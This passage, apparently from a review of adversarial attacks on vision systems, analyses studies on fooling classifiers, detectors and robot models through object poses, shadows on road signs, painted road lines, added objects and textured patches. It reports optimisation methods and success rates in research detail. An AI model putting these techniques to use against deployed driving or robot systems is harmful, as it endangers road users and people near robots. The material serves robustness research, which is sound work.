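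People might not have recognised all the objects in the other 97%. An object could be so far away that it looked small, and only its centre had to stay inside the picture, so most of it could be cut off. Alcorn and colleagues did not measure human accuracy on these random poses, and they call classifying an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

They also started from 100 correctly classified poses per object and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The figures below are medians.

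| Parameter changed | Values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

The smallest changes that cause errors may be even smaller than those found, because 100 random angles leave gaps of several degrees. But the starting poses were also random, and the network may have been close to an error in many of them. With a bus photographed from the front at a normal distance, it could take a larger change to cause an error.

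Other evidence suggests that the network failed on views unlike those in its training data. It misclassified three footballs in only 4% to 5% of random poses, presumably because a football looks much the same from every side. For a sample of the misclassified poses, a search of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same class found nothing similar. The network also failed on real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 misclassified photographs from the internet and rendered their own models in the same poses. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the network also misclassified the render in 98.3% of cases.

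### Random search, finite differences and a differentiable renderer

Random sampling is enough for an untargeted attack. For targeted attacks, Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways to search for a pose. Their targets for each object were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often, and they made 50 attempts at each. All three methods started from the best of 300 random poses and took 100 more steps.

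| Method | Attempts that reached the target label | Probability given to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences, ordinary renderer | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradient from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Finite differences estimate the slope for one parameter by raising and lowering it slightly and comparing the two losses. The method represented each angle by its sine and cosine, so it had nine parameters and needed 18 runs of the network per step, or 1,800 per attempt. Random search tried one new pose per step, or 100 per attempt. The 14-point advantage of finite differences came with 18 times as many runs, and random search might have done as well with the same number.

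The differentiable renderer did worst, but it also drew coarser pictures than the ordinary renderer and had a different lighting and camera set-up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its gradients. In preliminary tests, however, Alcorn and colleagues found finite differences more stable and effective than those gradients even when using the differentiable renderer, so picture quality alone doesn't explain the result. Their renderer smoothed the step that assigns colours to pixels, and they describe the resulting gradients as surprisingly noisy.

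### Other networks, and an attempt at retraining

Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and showed them to other networks. At the median, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so selecting poses that fooled Inception-v3 made almost no difference to AlexNet's error rate. The apparent transfer between these two networks mostly reflects that both generally fail on unusual poses.

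Results from the object detector YOLOv3 give better evidence of shared weaknesses. YOLOv3 correctly identified the object in 81.0% of poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, but in only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified. This test used the 13 objects that YOLOv3 detected well in ordinary views.

Alcorn and colleagues tried adversarial training with a fixed set of images, rather than attacking the network again as it learned. They added 1,300 misclassified renders of each of 30 objects to the ImageNet training set and trained a new AlexNet. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Each class had only one 3D model, so the network could learn to recognise one particular jeep without learning what jeeps look like from below. The renders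 also had their own labels and the same plain background, which gave the network another shortcut. The experiment shows that one 3D model per class is not enough, but it provides less evidence about training with hundreds.

### Small changes to a scene

Random poses are far from the ordinary view. Zeng and colleagues looked for small changes instead, and found it much harder to cause errors. One target was a model that answers questions about pictures of simple coloured objects, such as how many there are of a certain kind. The attacker could change the brightness and position of three lamps and the colour, position and rotation of the objects. The scenes were rendered in Blender, which doesn't provide gradients, so the attack estimated them with finite differences. It also penalised visible changes to the picture.

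Zeng and colleagues chose 100 images for which the model had answered every question correctly. Changes to the scene succeeded on 22 of them within 500 steps, and pixel noise succeeded on 66. The gap was wider on object classification, where pixel noise against AlexNet succeeded on 99 of 102 images and scene changes on 14, again within 500 steps.

Part of the gap comes from the penalty. Pixel noise can concentrate its small allowance of change where the network is sensitive, whereas turning an object uses much of that allowance on pixels that don't help the attack. The optimiser also matters, because finite differences follow a local slope and can stop at a low peak, as with the rotated photographs. Even pixel noise needed more than 500 steps, and it succeeded on 93 of the 100 pictures after 1,200. Zeng and colleagues stopped at 500 to save computation and acknowledge that a stronger optimiser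 might find more errors. The figure of 22 is therefore a lower bound on the number of these scenes in which a small change can cause an error.

Zeng and colleagues used a differentiable renderer to attack the question-answering model. The attack succeeded in 48.7% of cases by changing the light and 8.3% by changing the material. Changing the surface normals worked in 83.7%, close to the 96.3% for pixel noise. But the attacker could set the normal separately at every pixel, which gives nearly as much freedom as pixel noise, and normals chosen this way may not belong to any surface that someone could build. The attacks succeeded less often the more they were limited to changes that are possible in a real scene.

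Some successful attacks mainly changed the colour of the object the question was about. A large enough change would alter the correct answer, but Zeng and colleagues inspected the results and report that their penalty prevented this.

### A region of bad viewpoints

An attacker with a real camera can't place it at exactly the calculated angle, so a single bad viewpoint is of limited use. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched for a whole region of them. They also replaced bought models with a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a small network trained on about 100 photographs of an object. For any point in space and any viewing direction, a NeRF returns a colour and a density. The colour of a pixel is a weighted sum along the ray that passes through it:

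C = Σ Tᵢ · αᵢ · cᵢ, where Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour at the i-th point on the ray, αᵢ is its opacity, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past the points in front of it. If the first three points have opacities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are 0.1, 0.81 and 0.045, so the nearly opaque second point hides most of the third.

The attack parameters θ are the camera's three angles and three shifts. ViewFool looks for a probability distribution p over θ that solves

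max over p of E[ L(θ) ] + λ · H(p)

The entropy H is higher when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to the single worst viewpoint, because an average can't exceed the maximum.

A NeRF is differentiable, but computing the gradient for a 400-by-400-pixel picture would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Dong and colleagues therefore used the smoothed gradient, which needs only loss values. They ran 100 steps with 50 viewpoints per step.

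The method was tested on NeRFs of 100 synthetic objects. The table gives the share of pictures that each classifier got wrong. The last two rows use the viewpoint at the centre of the region and a picture of the original object instead of its NeRF copy.

| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| ViewFool region, λ = 0 | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| ViewFool region, λ = 0.01 | 88.8% | 82.1% |
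| Centre of region, original object, λ = 0 | 87% | 77% |
| Centre of region, original object, λ = 0.01 | 91% | 88% |

The entropy term raised the standard deviation of the yaw angle on ResNet-50 from 4.6° to 21.6° and lowered the error rate in the region by only 3 points. It also made the centre more reliable for pictures that did not come from the NeRF. The comparison with random viewpoints overstates ViewFool's advantage, because the first row is the average over 100 random views, not the worst. When about half of all random views cause an error, trying a handful would usually be enough to find one. ViewFool's advantage over random search is that it finds a region where nearly every view causes an error.

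Dong and colleagues then photographed eight real objects with a phone, built NeRFs from the photographs and filmed each object from close to the calculated viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven objects, including a school bus, a shoe and a keyboard. It never misclassified the orange, which, like the footballs, has no unusual side. Dong and colleagues did not film the objects from random viewpoints for comparison, so the test shows that real objects have bad views but not how much the search helped to find them.

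ImageNet-V is a set of 10,000 rendered pictures built from the viewpoint regions found against ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers tested scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V, from a large vision transformer, was 49.85%. Networks trained against pixel noise did not do well either.

ViewFool's distribution has a single peak, but an object may have separate regions of bad viewpoints, such as below and behind it, as *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues used a mixture of bell curves to build a larger dataset, ImageNet-V+.

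### Shadows on road signs

An attacker who can't move the sign or the camera may still be able to change the light. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) cast a triangular shadow on a road sign. The attack parameters are the six coordinates of the triangle's corners. To draw the shadow digitally, they multiplied the lightness of every pixel inside the triangle by a coefficient k and left the hue unchanged. In photographs of real shadows, k averaged 0.43. The attacker measures k beforehand with a test shadow rather than optimising it.

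Zhong and colleagues first tried to estimate gradients from queries, but the estimates either vanished or became enormous. They blame the whole-pixel coordinates and the yes-or-no test of whether a pixel lies inside the triangle, the same difficulties as with an occluder that has a hard edge. They switched to particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate triangles moves through the space of coordinates. Each candidate θ has a velocity u and updates it by

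u ← c₀·u + c₁·r₁·(θ_own − θ) + c₂·r₂·(θ_group − θ)

then moves to θ + u. Here θ_own is the best position that this candidate has found, θ_group is the best that any of them has found, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers, and the constants c set the balance. If the attack fails, it restarts from new positions, up to five runs in all.

With k = 0.43, the attack succeeded on 98.2% of test images of US signs and 90.5% of German ones. Successful attacks took an average of 91 queries on the US signs and 127 on the German ones. With a fainter shadow, k = 0.70, the success rates fell to 72.7% and 66.7%. Zhong and colleagues had removed images in which the sign was already dark, and they attacked small classifiers made for road signs. Their tables don't include a success rate for randomly placed shadows, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the search.

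For physical tests, the researchers optimised the average loss over random changes in brightness, perspective, blur and k. They then used a piece of cardboard to shade a real 25 mph speed limit sign and filmed it while approaching. The classifier got all 220 frames wrong and read 95.9% of them as a 35 mph limit, so a majority vote over frames would not have corrected the error. Its error rates were 95% to 100% on four signs lit by a torch in a dark stairwell. In the outdoor test, the researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame, so they did not test a detector, which would have to find the sign first.

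A fixed piece of cardboard works only at certain times, because the sun moves. In a simulation, a shadow designed for 8:30 a.m. made the classifier misread a German 30 km/h sign from 8:28:07 to 8:30:52. On other signs, the effect lasted from under a minute to several minutes. Zhong and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to time an attack.

They also retrained the classifiers with random shadows, which takes less computation than searching for the worst shadow each time. The attack's success rate fell from 98.2% to 59.1% on US signs and from 90.5% to 74.4% on German signs, and the attack needed several times as many queries. The classifiers lost almost no accuracy on clean images.

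### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

Later networks handle unusual poses much better than Inception-v3, but the improvement is uneven. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, without a background. People and models chose between the right name and one plausible wrong name, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

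| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The rotated images were harder than a random sample. The researchers picked 45 of the 96 because EfficientNet, a strong classifier left out of the comparison, got them wrong. In an earlier study, EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random poses. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the 51 rotated images that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on the other 45. Weighting the two groups by that 14.5% failure rate gives about 76% for random poses, which is still well below human accuracy.

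Gemini's result shows that a neural network need not fail on rotated objects. Ollikka and colleagues could not say whether the result came from different training data or from the chance to reconsider the picture in light of the two names. All the vision-language models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Ollikka and colleagues also did not search for each model's worst pose. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, ran such a search against vision-language models. From single photographs, they created three-dimensional changes that degraded the models' performance, and they reproduced some of these changes with real objects. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) reports that optimised lighting also significantly degraded the performance of advanced vision-language models. It used a generative model to relight photographs, so the lighting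 is less physically exact than a renderer's.

Tests from late 2025 and 2026 mostly measure skills other than naming an object. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), image models had to match regions of an object across viewpoints. DINOv3 generally did best, but it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands at extreme angles. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) gave vision-language models a demonstration of a task and asked them to judge from a picture how far the task had progressed. Most did substantially worse when the picture and the demonstration came from different cameras, and small and medium-sized models lost the most. Even GPT-5 improved only modestly across views when it reasoned step by step.

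The largest drops occur in robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which moving the camera lowered success on simulated tasks from over 90% to below 30%. Much of this drop may come from training with too few camera positions. In *G3VLA* (2026), a robot model trained on 16 viewpoints succeeded on 86.1% of tasks from those viewpoints and 80.6% from eight new ones. Adding information about the scene's geometry during training raised these rates to 89.1% and 87.0%. The test viewpoints were fixed in advance, so a search for the worst camera position could find lower rates.

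## Adding and moving objects, and effects at a distance

An attacker can also leave the target unchanged and add another object to the scene. The attack parameters then describe which object to add and where. Object detectors report every object separately, so it is easy to see effects at a distance on objects the attacker did not touch.

### How a detector finds and names objects

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, works in four steps:

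1. A convolutional network turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid with a list of numbers at each position.
2. A second network proposes rectangles that probably contain an object.
3. A third network takes the features inside each rectangle, adjusts its edges and assigns a probability to each class.
4. The program discards boxes with low probabilities and removes duplicates.

Single-stage detectors such as YOLO divide the image into a grid and predict a fixed number of boxes for each cell, without first generating region proposals. This is faster but usually less precise.

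Most detectors remove duplicate boxes with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The overlap of two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

### How one object can affect another

Each position in the feature map depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. In deep networks this region is large in theory, but its centre has far more influence than its edges. A new object beside a cup can therefore change the cup's features, while one across the room normally has little effect. The rectangle around the cup also contains some background, and anything that appears there contributes to the classification.

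Non-local layers remove the limit on distance. They compute the same kind of weighted average as the attention layers in a transformer. If xₘ is the list of features at position m, the layer adds to position k a multiple of

yₖ = Σ aₖₘ · g(xₘ), where aₖₘ = exp(q(xₖ)·r(xₘ)) / Σⱼ exp(q(xₖ)·r(xⱼ))

and training sets the functions g, q and r. The distance between k and m does not appear in the formula. With 1,000 positions and all exponents at zero, each position has a weight of 0.1%. If a patch raises the exponent at one position to 7, the weight of that position rises to 52%, wherever it is in the image.

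A detector can also learn which objects tend to appear together. If most computer mice in the training pictures lie next to keyboards, a keyboard becomes evidence for a mouse, and replacing the keyboard with an unrelated object may weaken that evidence.

Non-maximum suppression can let a change in one box affect others. Suppose three people stand close together in boxes A, B and C, which are the same size and each a quarter of a width further along than the last. Neighbouring boxes overlap by 0.6, and A and C by 0.33. With confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the program keeps A, deletes B and keeps C. If a sign then covers part of A and lowers its confidence to 0.6, the program starts with B and deletes both A and C. The person in box C disappears from the output although the sign doesn't cover them. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that such chain reactions explain some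 of their results. However, a chain reaction can start only if something else has changed a confidence, and it spreads only through overlapping boxes.

### Pasting an object at every position

For the experiment with the elephant in the living room, Rosenfeld and colleagues used pictures from COCO, a dataset in which people have outlined every object. They copied only the pixels inside an object's outline, pasted them into a picture, and moved the cut-out in steps of 10 pixels, which typically gave about a thousand versions of the picture. The detector often missed the pasted elephant, and at one position labelled it a chair. Similar errors occurred with other randomly chosen objects and pictures, and in all five detectors tested.

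For their count over 29 pictures, they used steps of 5 pixels, matched the boxes before and after pasting, and computed

S = (sum of the overlaps of matched boxes) / max(boxes after pasting − 1, boxes before)

The subtracted 1 accounts for the pasted object's own box. A position counts as affected if S is below a threshold. The table gives the percentage of affected positions.

| Positions counted | S below 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
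|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| All, ignoring changes of label | 6.6% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 75.5% |
| No object more than 20% covered | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| No object covered at all | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

The choice of threshold matters because S is an average over the whole picture. If one of ten objects vanishes and the other nine boxes do not move, S is 0.9, and the position does not count as affected at a threshold of 0.5. It does count at 0.95, but so do positions where every box has only shifted slightly. In pictures with fewer than 20 objects, the share of positions at which an uncovered object vanished or changed its label therefore probably lies between 4.5% and 9%. The table's caption instead describes the threshold as the overlap that each box must reach, but this definition leads to the same range.

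Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, ran a larger test with more natural pictures. Their program inserted objects that suited the scene, scaled them to a normal size, and kept them from overlapping existing objects. It also searched for positions likely to cause errors. On eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, it found errors in 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1%. This rate is higher than Rosenfeld and colleagues' partly because the program searched for error-prone positions and partly because a single lost object counted as an error.

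Detectors seem to miss objects more often than they relabel them. When Wang and Su checked the errors by hand, they found missed and invented objects but no relabeled ones. In the 2018 experiment, ignoring label changes lowered the share of affected positions only from 20.6% to 15.9% at a threshold of 0.5.

### Pasting artefacts or unfamiliar context

A pasted elephant could disturb a detector because elephants do not normally stand in living rooms, or because the cut-out has abrupt edges that a camera would not record.

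To test whether the errors depend on unfamiliar combinations of objects, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects to another place in the same picture. The model still made errors, such as labeling a cow's foot near a television as a remote control, and the bottom of a partly covered plant near someone's hand as a handbag or a cup. Errors do not require unfamiliar combinations, then, and familiar ones may even lead the model to the wrong label. But this control covered only four pictures, and the copies still had cut-out edges.

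Rosenfeld and colleagues also blanked out pixels to examine why YOLOv3 had labelled a partly visible cat a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box made no difference, but also blacking out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat changed the label to "cat". When the researchers then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". The cat's label therefore depended on surrounding pixels both inside and outside the box. They believe that mixing an object's features with those of its surroundings causes most of the errors, which is plausible, but they demonstrate it on a single cat.

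None of these tests isolates the effect of the pasted object's edges. One way to do so would be to cut a piece of wallpaper to the outline of an elephant and paste it onto the same wall. If the detector still missed the cup, the error would not depend on the elephant's appearance.

### People and objects out of context

People use context too. In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022) replaced household objects in simulated rooms with unfamiliar shapes. Each shape followed a rule, such as appearing in a certain room or next to a certain object. In an online experiment with 160 people, participants watched 40 short clips and then had to work out from the surroundings which shape was hidden behind a black box. They did better than chance without labels or feedback, and labels improved their average only slightly. Several neural networks trained without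 labels did better than the participants.

So the human advantage doesn't come from ignoring the surroundings or using them better. In this task, context was the only evidence available, whereas the cup in the living room was in plain view. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recognised objects out of context, but more slowly. This suggests that, given enough time, people can let what they see of an object override what they expect. A direct comparison would involve showing people the same pasted scenes for a limited time and asking about the cup.

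### A patch far from the stop sign

If a detector has a non-local layer, an optimised pattern can affect detections much further away than an ordinary object can. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *New Threats against Object Detector with Non-local Block*, added such a layer to a Faster R-CNN and kept the original detector as a control. For each detector, they used gradients to optimise one patch that made it miss stop signs and another that made it detect boats that weren't there. The training pictures were 721 frames from car cameras.

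The patches were tested on 4,073 frames from other videos. The patch for removing stop signs was 1.5 times as wide and high as the sign and was placed below it, with a gap between them.

| Result | Original detector | With non-local layer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs detected without a patch | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Images in which the patch made a stop sign disappear | 7.6% | 52.7% |
| Images in which a boat appeared away from the patch | 0% | 53.5% |

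The extra layer improved ordinary detection by 2 percentage points but made the attack succeed about seven times as often. Each detector was tested with a patch optimised for it, so the attack's low success rate against the original detector was not due to using a patch made for another network.

Huang and colleagues also moved the patch around an 11 by 11 grid of positions centred on the sign, without re-optimising it. With the non-local layer, the success rate was above 30% at most positions, including some more than seven sign widths away. Without the layer, the patch worked only very close to the sign. This fits the theory because the weights in a non-local layer do not depend on distance, while influence within an ordinary receptive field fades quickly with distance.

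The attack also worked with printed patches. In videos of a small printed stop sign, the detection rate for the detector with the non-local layer fell from 87–90% to about 48% (the figures differ slightly between the paper's text and table). A printed patch for the other attack raised the share of frames with a false boat detection from 0.8% to 31.3%.

The 52.7% for the patch and the 4.5% for pasted objects are not directly comparable. The patch had 120,000 adjustable colour values, and its rate is the share of images in which it worked at one fixed position relative to the sign. The 4.5% is an average over positions that nobody had selected. If a picture has 400 positions without overlap and 4.5% of them cause an error, an attacker has 18 to choose from, and a search could succeed in most pictures. If the harmful positions are concentrated in a few pictures, searching helps much less. An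 attacker using an ordinary object must search again for each picture, but does not need the model's gradients, and nobody would think the object strange.

### Lines painted on a road

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues attacked a model's driving actions rather than its labels. They painted black lines on a road in the driving simulator CARLA, where a neural network trained on human driving computed the steering angle directly from the camera image.

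The attacker chose the position and rotation of one or two lines, a total of two to four parameters. Each test drive took 20 to 40 seconds, and the simulator had no usable gradients. A grid over four parameters would have taken 12,960 drives, so the researchers used Bayesian optimisation, with 400 random drives and 600 chosen by the optimiser. This method found more successful patterns than grid or random search in the same number of drives.

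The choice of loss made a large difference to the collision rate. A simple sum of the steering angles is near zero for a car that swerves right and then corrects to the left, even if the car left its lane in between. Adding up the absolute differences from the normal steering angles avoids this cancellation. With this second loss, 95.2% of the 600 chosen drives on right turns ended in a collision, compared with 9.5% for the simple sum. On straight roads the rates were 7.5% and 0%, and on left turns neither loss produced any collisions. These percentages describe the drives made during the search, many of which repeated small variations of a pattern that already worked, so they do not show that 95% of right turns are vulnerable.

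Making the car follow a chosen route was harder. An attempt succeeded only if the car took the attacker's route without leaving its lane or hitting anything. Boloor and colleagues made a car that should have turned right go straight in 25.9% of attempts and turn left in 1.4%. They never made a car turn left when it should have gone straight.

To find out why the lines changed the steering, they traced the network's strongest internal activations back to the pixels that caused them. On an ordinary right turn, these activations came mainly from the yellow centre line. With the black lines on the road, they came mostly from those lines and resembled the response to a kerb on a left turn, and the steering changed from right to left. The lines therefore seem to have added evidence for a barrier. They lay on the road surface that the network had to read, so this is not an effect at a distance in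 the same sense as the vanishing cup.

Gradients were missing partly because of how the attacker set up the problem. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) recorded three slightly different drives on the unpainted road, to allow for the car's attempts to correct its course. They then drew coloured rectangles into the recorded frames with a differentiable program. The method needed 61 simulator runs instead of 1,000. With one rectangle (7 parameters), the average deviation from the normal path was 0.89, against 0.85 for Bayesian optimisation. With five rectangles (35 parameters), it was 1.33 against 0.84. As with the traffic signs of Venkatesh and colleagues, gradients helped most when there were many parameters.

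### Distractors in front of robots

The most recent tests of added objects concern robot models that act on camera images and instructions, known as vision-language-action models. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) placed 1 to 12 household objects at random around the target in a realistic simulator. They left out objects that would have made the instruction ambiguous and never hid more than half of the target. They generated 6,000 scenes, and the three models tested on all the tasks gave these results:

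| Model | Success in original scenes | Success with distractors | Success without touching a distractor | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% | 84.0% |
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 87.2% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 68.4% |

The simulator rendered the distractors as part of the scene, so pasted edges cannot explain these drops. A test with real objects and a real robot arm showed the same downward trend. But collisions were so common that part of the loss must come from objects blocking the arm rather than from recognition errors.

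Rasouli and colleagues also report separate results for scenes where a distractor partly hid the target. For π0, they give success rates of 34.6% without occlusion and 12.4% with it. These figures add up exactly to π0's overall rate of 47.0%, and CogACT's figures also add up to its overall rate, so they appear to be shares of all scenes rather than success rates for each kind of scene. When the researchers grouped the scenes by how much of the target was hidden, success fell steeply until roughly 20% occlusion and then levelled off, although SpatialVLA dropped to zero at the highest level.

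Some failures clearly involved recognition. Robots picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, or a blue can of meat instead of a green can of 7UP. In one scene the arm passed over the right can without reaching for it. The models also failed in different scenes. π0 and CogACT had nearly the same average success, but only about 45% of CogACT's successes were in scenes where π0 also succeeded. An arrangement that makes one model fail may not affect another, so an attacker would have to search again for each model.

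Training on examples with distractors helps only partly. When Rasouli and colleagues added 45 such examples for each skill, the success rate of π0 on the real robot rose from 47% to 65%, and the share of failed grasps fell from 29% to 23%.

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports a steeper fall. All the models succeeded at least 80% of the time without distractors, but the existing ones dropped below 10% as the number of distractors rose. A version that first locates the object named in the instruction still succeeded about 80% of the time with seven distractors. The distractors came from the eight objects used in training, so the robots had learned to grasp all of them, and the test mostly measures whether a robot follows the instruction. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*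 (2026), the newer model π0.5 left a distractor alone in 85% of trials in simple scenes, but in clutter the models tested tended to grasp whatever conspicuous object was within reach.

Added objects therefore still disrupt recent models, but it is less certain that they still affect the recognition of objects far from them in the scene. The direct measurements on detectors date from 2018 to 2020, and the robot tests record only what the arm did. A robot that grabs the screwdriver instead of the spoon may have recognised the spoon correctly and still chosen the wrong object. Asking a current detector or vision-language model to name the spoon, with and without a screwdriver at the other end of the table, would settle the question more easily than another robot experiment.

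### Objects with optimised surfaces

Attackers can also optimise the surface of the object they add. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a texture on a sphere with a 3-centimetre radius and placed it at random in a robot's workspace. The sphere lowered the average success of two models, π0 and RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9% in simulation. In harder scenes, which also had random lighting and irrelevant objects, success fell to about 2%.

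They had no access to gradients, so they estimated them from random changes, much as with the smoothed loss. Each step changes all 49,152 colour values of the texture at once and compares two robot runs with opposite changes. The changes start at 0.01 per colour value, which will rarely decide whether the robot completes its task, even though task failure has the largest weight in the loss. The printed formula also rewards keeping the robot close to its normal path, but this is presumably a sign error only in the text.

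For both reasons, the textured sphere needs to be compared with a plain one in the same positions, because only the additional drop can be attributed to the texture. In tests by Rasouli and colleagues, ordinary household objects lowered success by 24 to 35 percentage points, although those scenes contained up to 12 objects instead of one small sphere.

An attacker who can compute gradients can optimise an object's surface more directly. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes textured objects that were optimised on one control network but also misled networks with other architectures. They still worked when moved mid-task or when other things hid 40% to 70% of them. Unlike a flat patch, which has to face the camera, these objects are optimised on every side, so an attacker does not need to know where the robot will look from.

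## Rewriting a scene with an image editor

With a generative image model, an attacker can change the street, the weather and the paint on a bus at once. The attack parameters θ are either a latent code, the list of numbers from which the model builds a picture, or a written instruction. The model can also turn the bus into a tram, in which case a classifier that outputs "tram" is correct. The main difficulty in judging these attacks is therefore determining whether the edit preserved the true label.

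### Searching a generator's latent code

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, built attack images from scratch. They trained a generator g(z, y) that turns random numbers z and a class y into a picture of that class. Then they used gradients to look for a z that minimises

−log f(target | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · (movement of z from its starting point) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y))

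The first term pushes the attacked classifier f towards the wrong label. The second keeps z near a random starting point, so that the search doesn't produce the same picture every time. The third uses another classifier c, trained together with the generator, to keep the picture in class y.

The researchers used an untargeted version of this loss to attack two MNIST classifiers certified against pixel noise. They generated 1,000 pictures per digit that fooled each classifier and showed every picture to five online workers. The majority saw the intended digit in 86.6% of pictures for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. The remaining pictures no longer showed the intended digit, even though c was meant to prevent this. Worker error does not explain the shortfall, since the majority vote matched the label on 99.6% of real digits. For pictures of the digit 1, the majority saw the intended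 digit in only 48.3% and 57.3% of cases. A 1 is a single stroke, so it is probably hard to make a classifier misread it without adding ink that turns it into something else.

In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), a majority of three workers agreed with the intended class on 99.2% of 4,800 pictures. The pictures covered only 12 classes, ten of them types of scene, so few would have been close to the border between two classes.

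### Guiding a diffusion model with gradients

Most newer attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise. At each step, a network estimates the noise ε in the current picture xₜ and removes part of it. The estimate also gives a preview of the finished picture,

x̂₀ = (xₜ − β · ε) / α

where α and β are the amounts of picture and noise at that step. An attacker can run a classifier on the preview, compute the gradient towards a wrong label, and shift every step slightly in that direction.

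*AdvDiff* (2023) steered a diffusion model with a classifier's gradient. According to Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, the result is usually the picture that the model would have made anyway, plus something close to ordinary pixel noise. NatADiff makes two main changes. It averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the preview, because cropping, rotating or shifting a picture tends to spoil such noise. It also uses a second prompt that names both classes. If the attacker wants a burger that the classifier labels a banana, the noise estimate becomes

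ε + (1 − μ) · ω · (ε_burger − ε) + μ · ρ · (ε_both − ε) − s · β · g

Here ε_burger and ε_both are the estimates for the prompts "burger" and "banana and burger", g is the classifier's gradient scaled to length 1, and ω, ρ and s set the strength of each influence. The number μ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the picture moves towards containing both foods. At some steps the program also adds noise back and repeats the step, which lets the model repair damage.

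The table shows how often three classifiers misclassified the edited images when the attacker had only ResNet-50's gradients. ViT-H is a very large vision transformer, and Swin-B is a smaller one.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 5.3% | 4.5% | 10.9% |
| PGD pixel noise | 99.4% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| AdvDiff's guidance, random target | 99.6% | 30.8% | 25.8% |
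| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 49.0% | 36.8% |
| NatADiff, most similar class as target | 99.3% | 65.2% | 45.3% |

The last three attacks generate new pictures instead of changing photographs, so the first row is the wrong baseline for them. The third row gives a better one. Pixel noise made for ResNet-50 had almost no effect on Swin-B, so if AdvDiff's guidance mostly adds such noise, the 30.8% must come largely from the generated pictures themselves. AdvDiff's rate also stayed between 26% and 40% on every classifier it wasn't aimed at, whichever of three classifiers supplied the gradients. Some of these errors may occur because the generator draws the wrong object. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called a crane, and the prompt "crane" could mean either. Against this baseline, NatADiff with random targets added about 18 percentage points on Swin-B,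 rather than the 44 it appears to add when compared with photographs.

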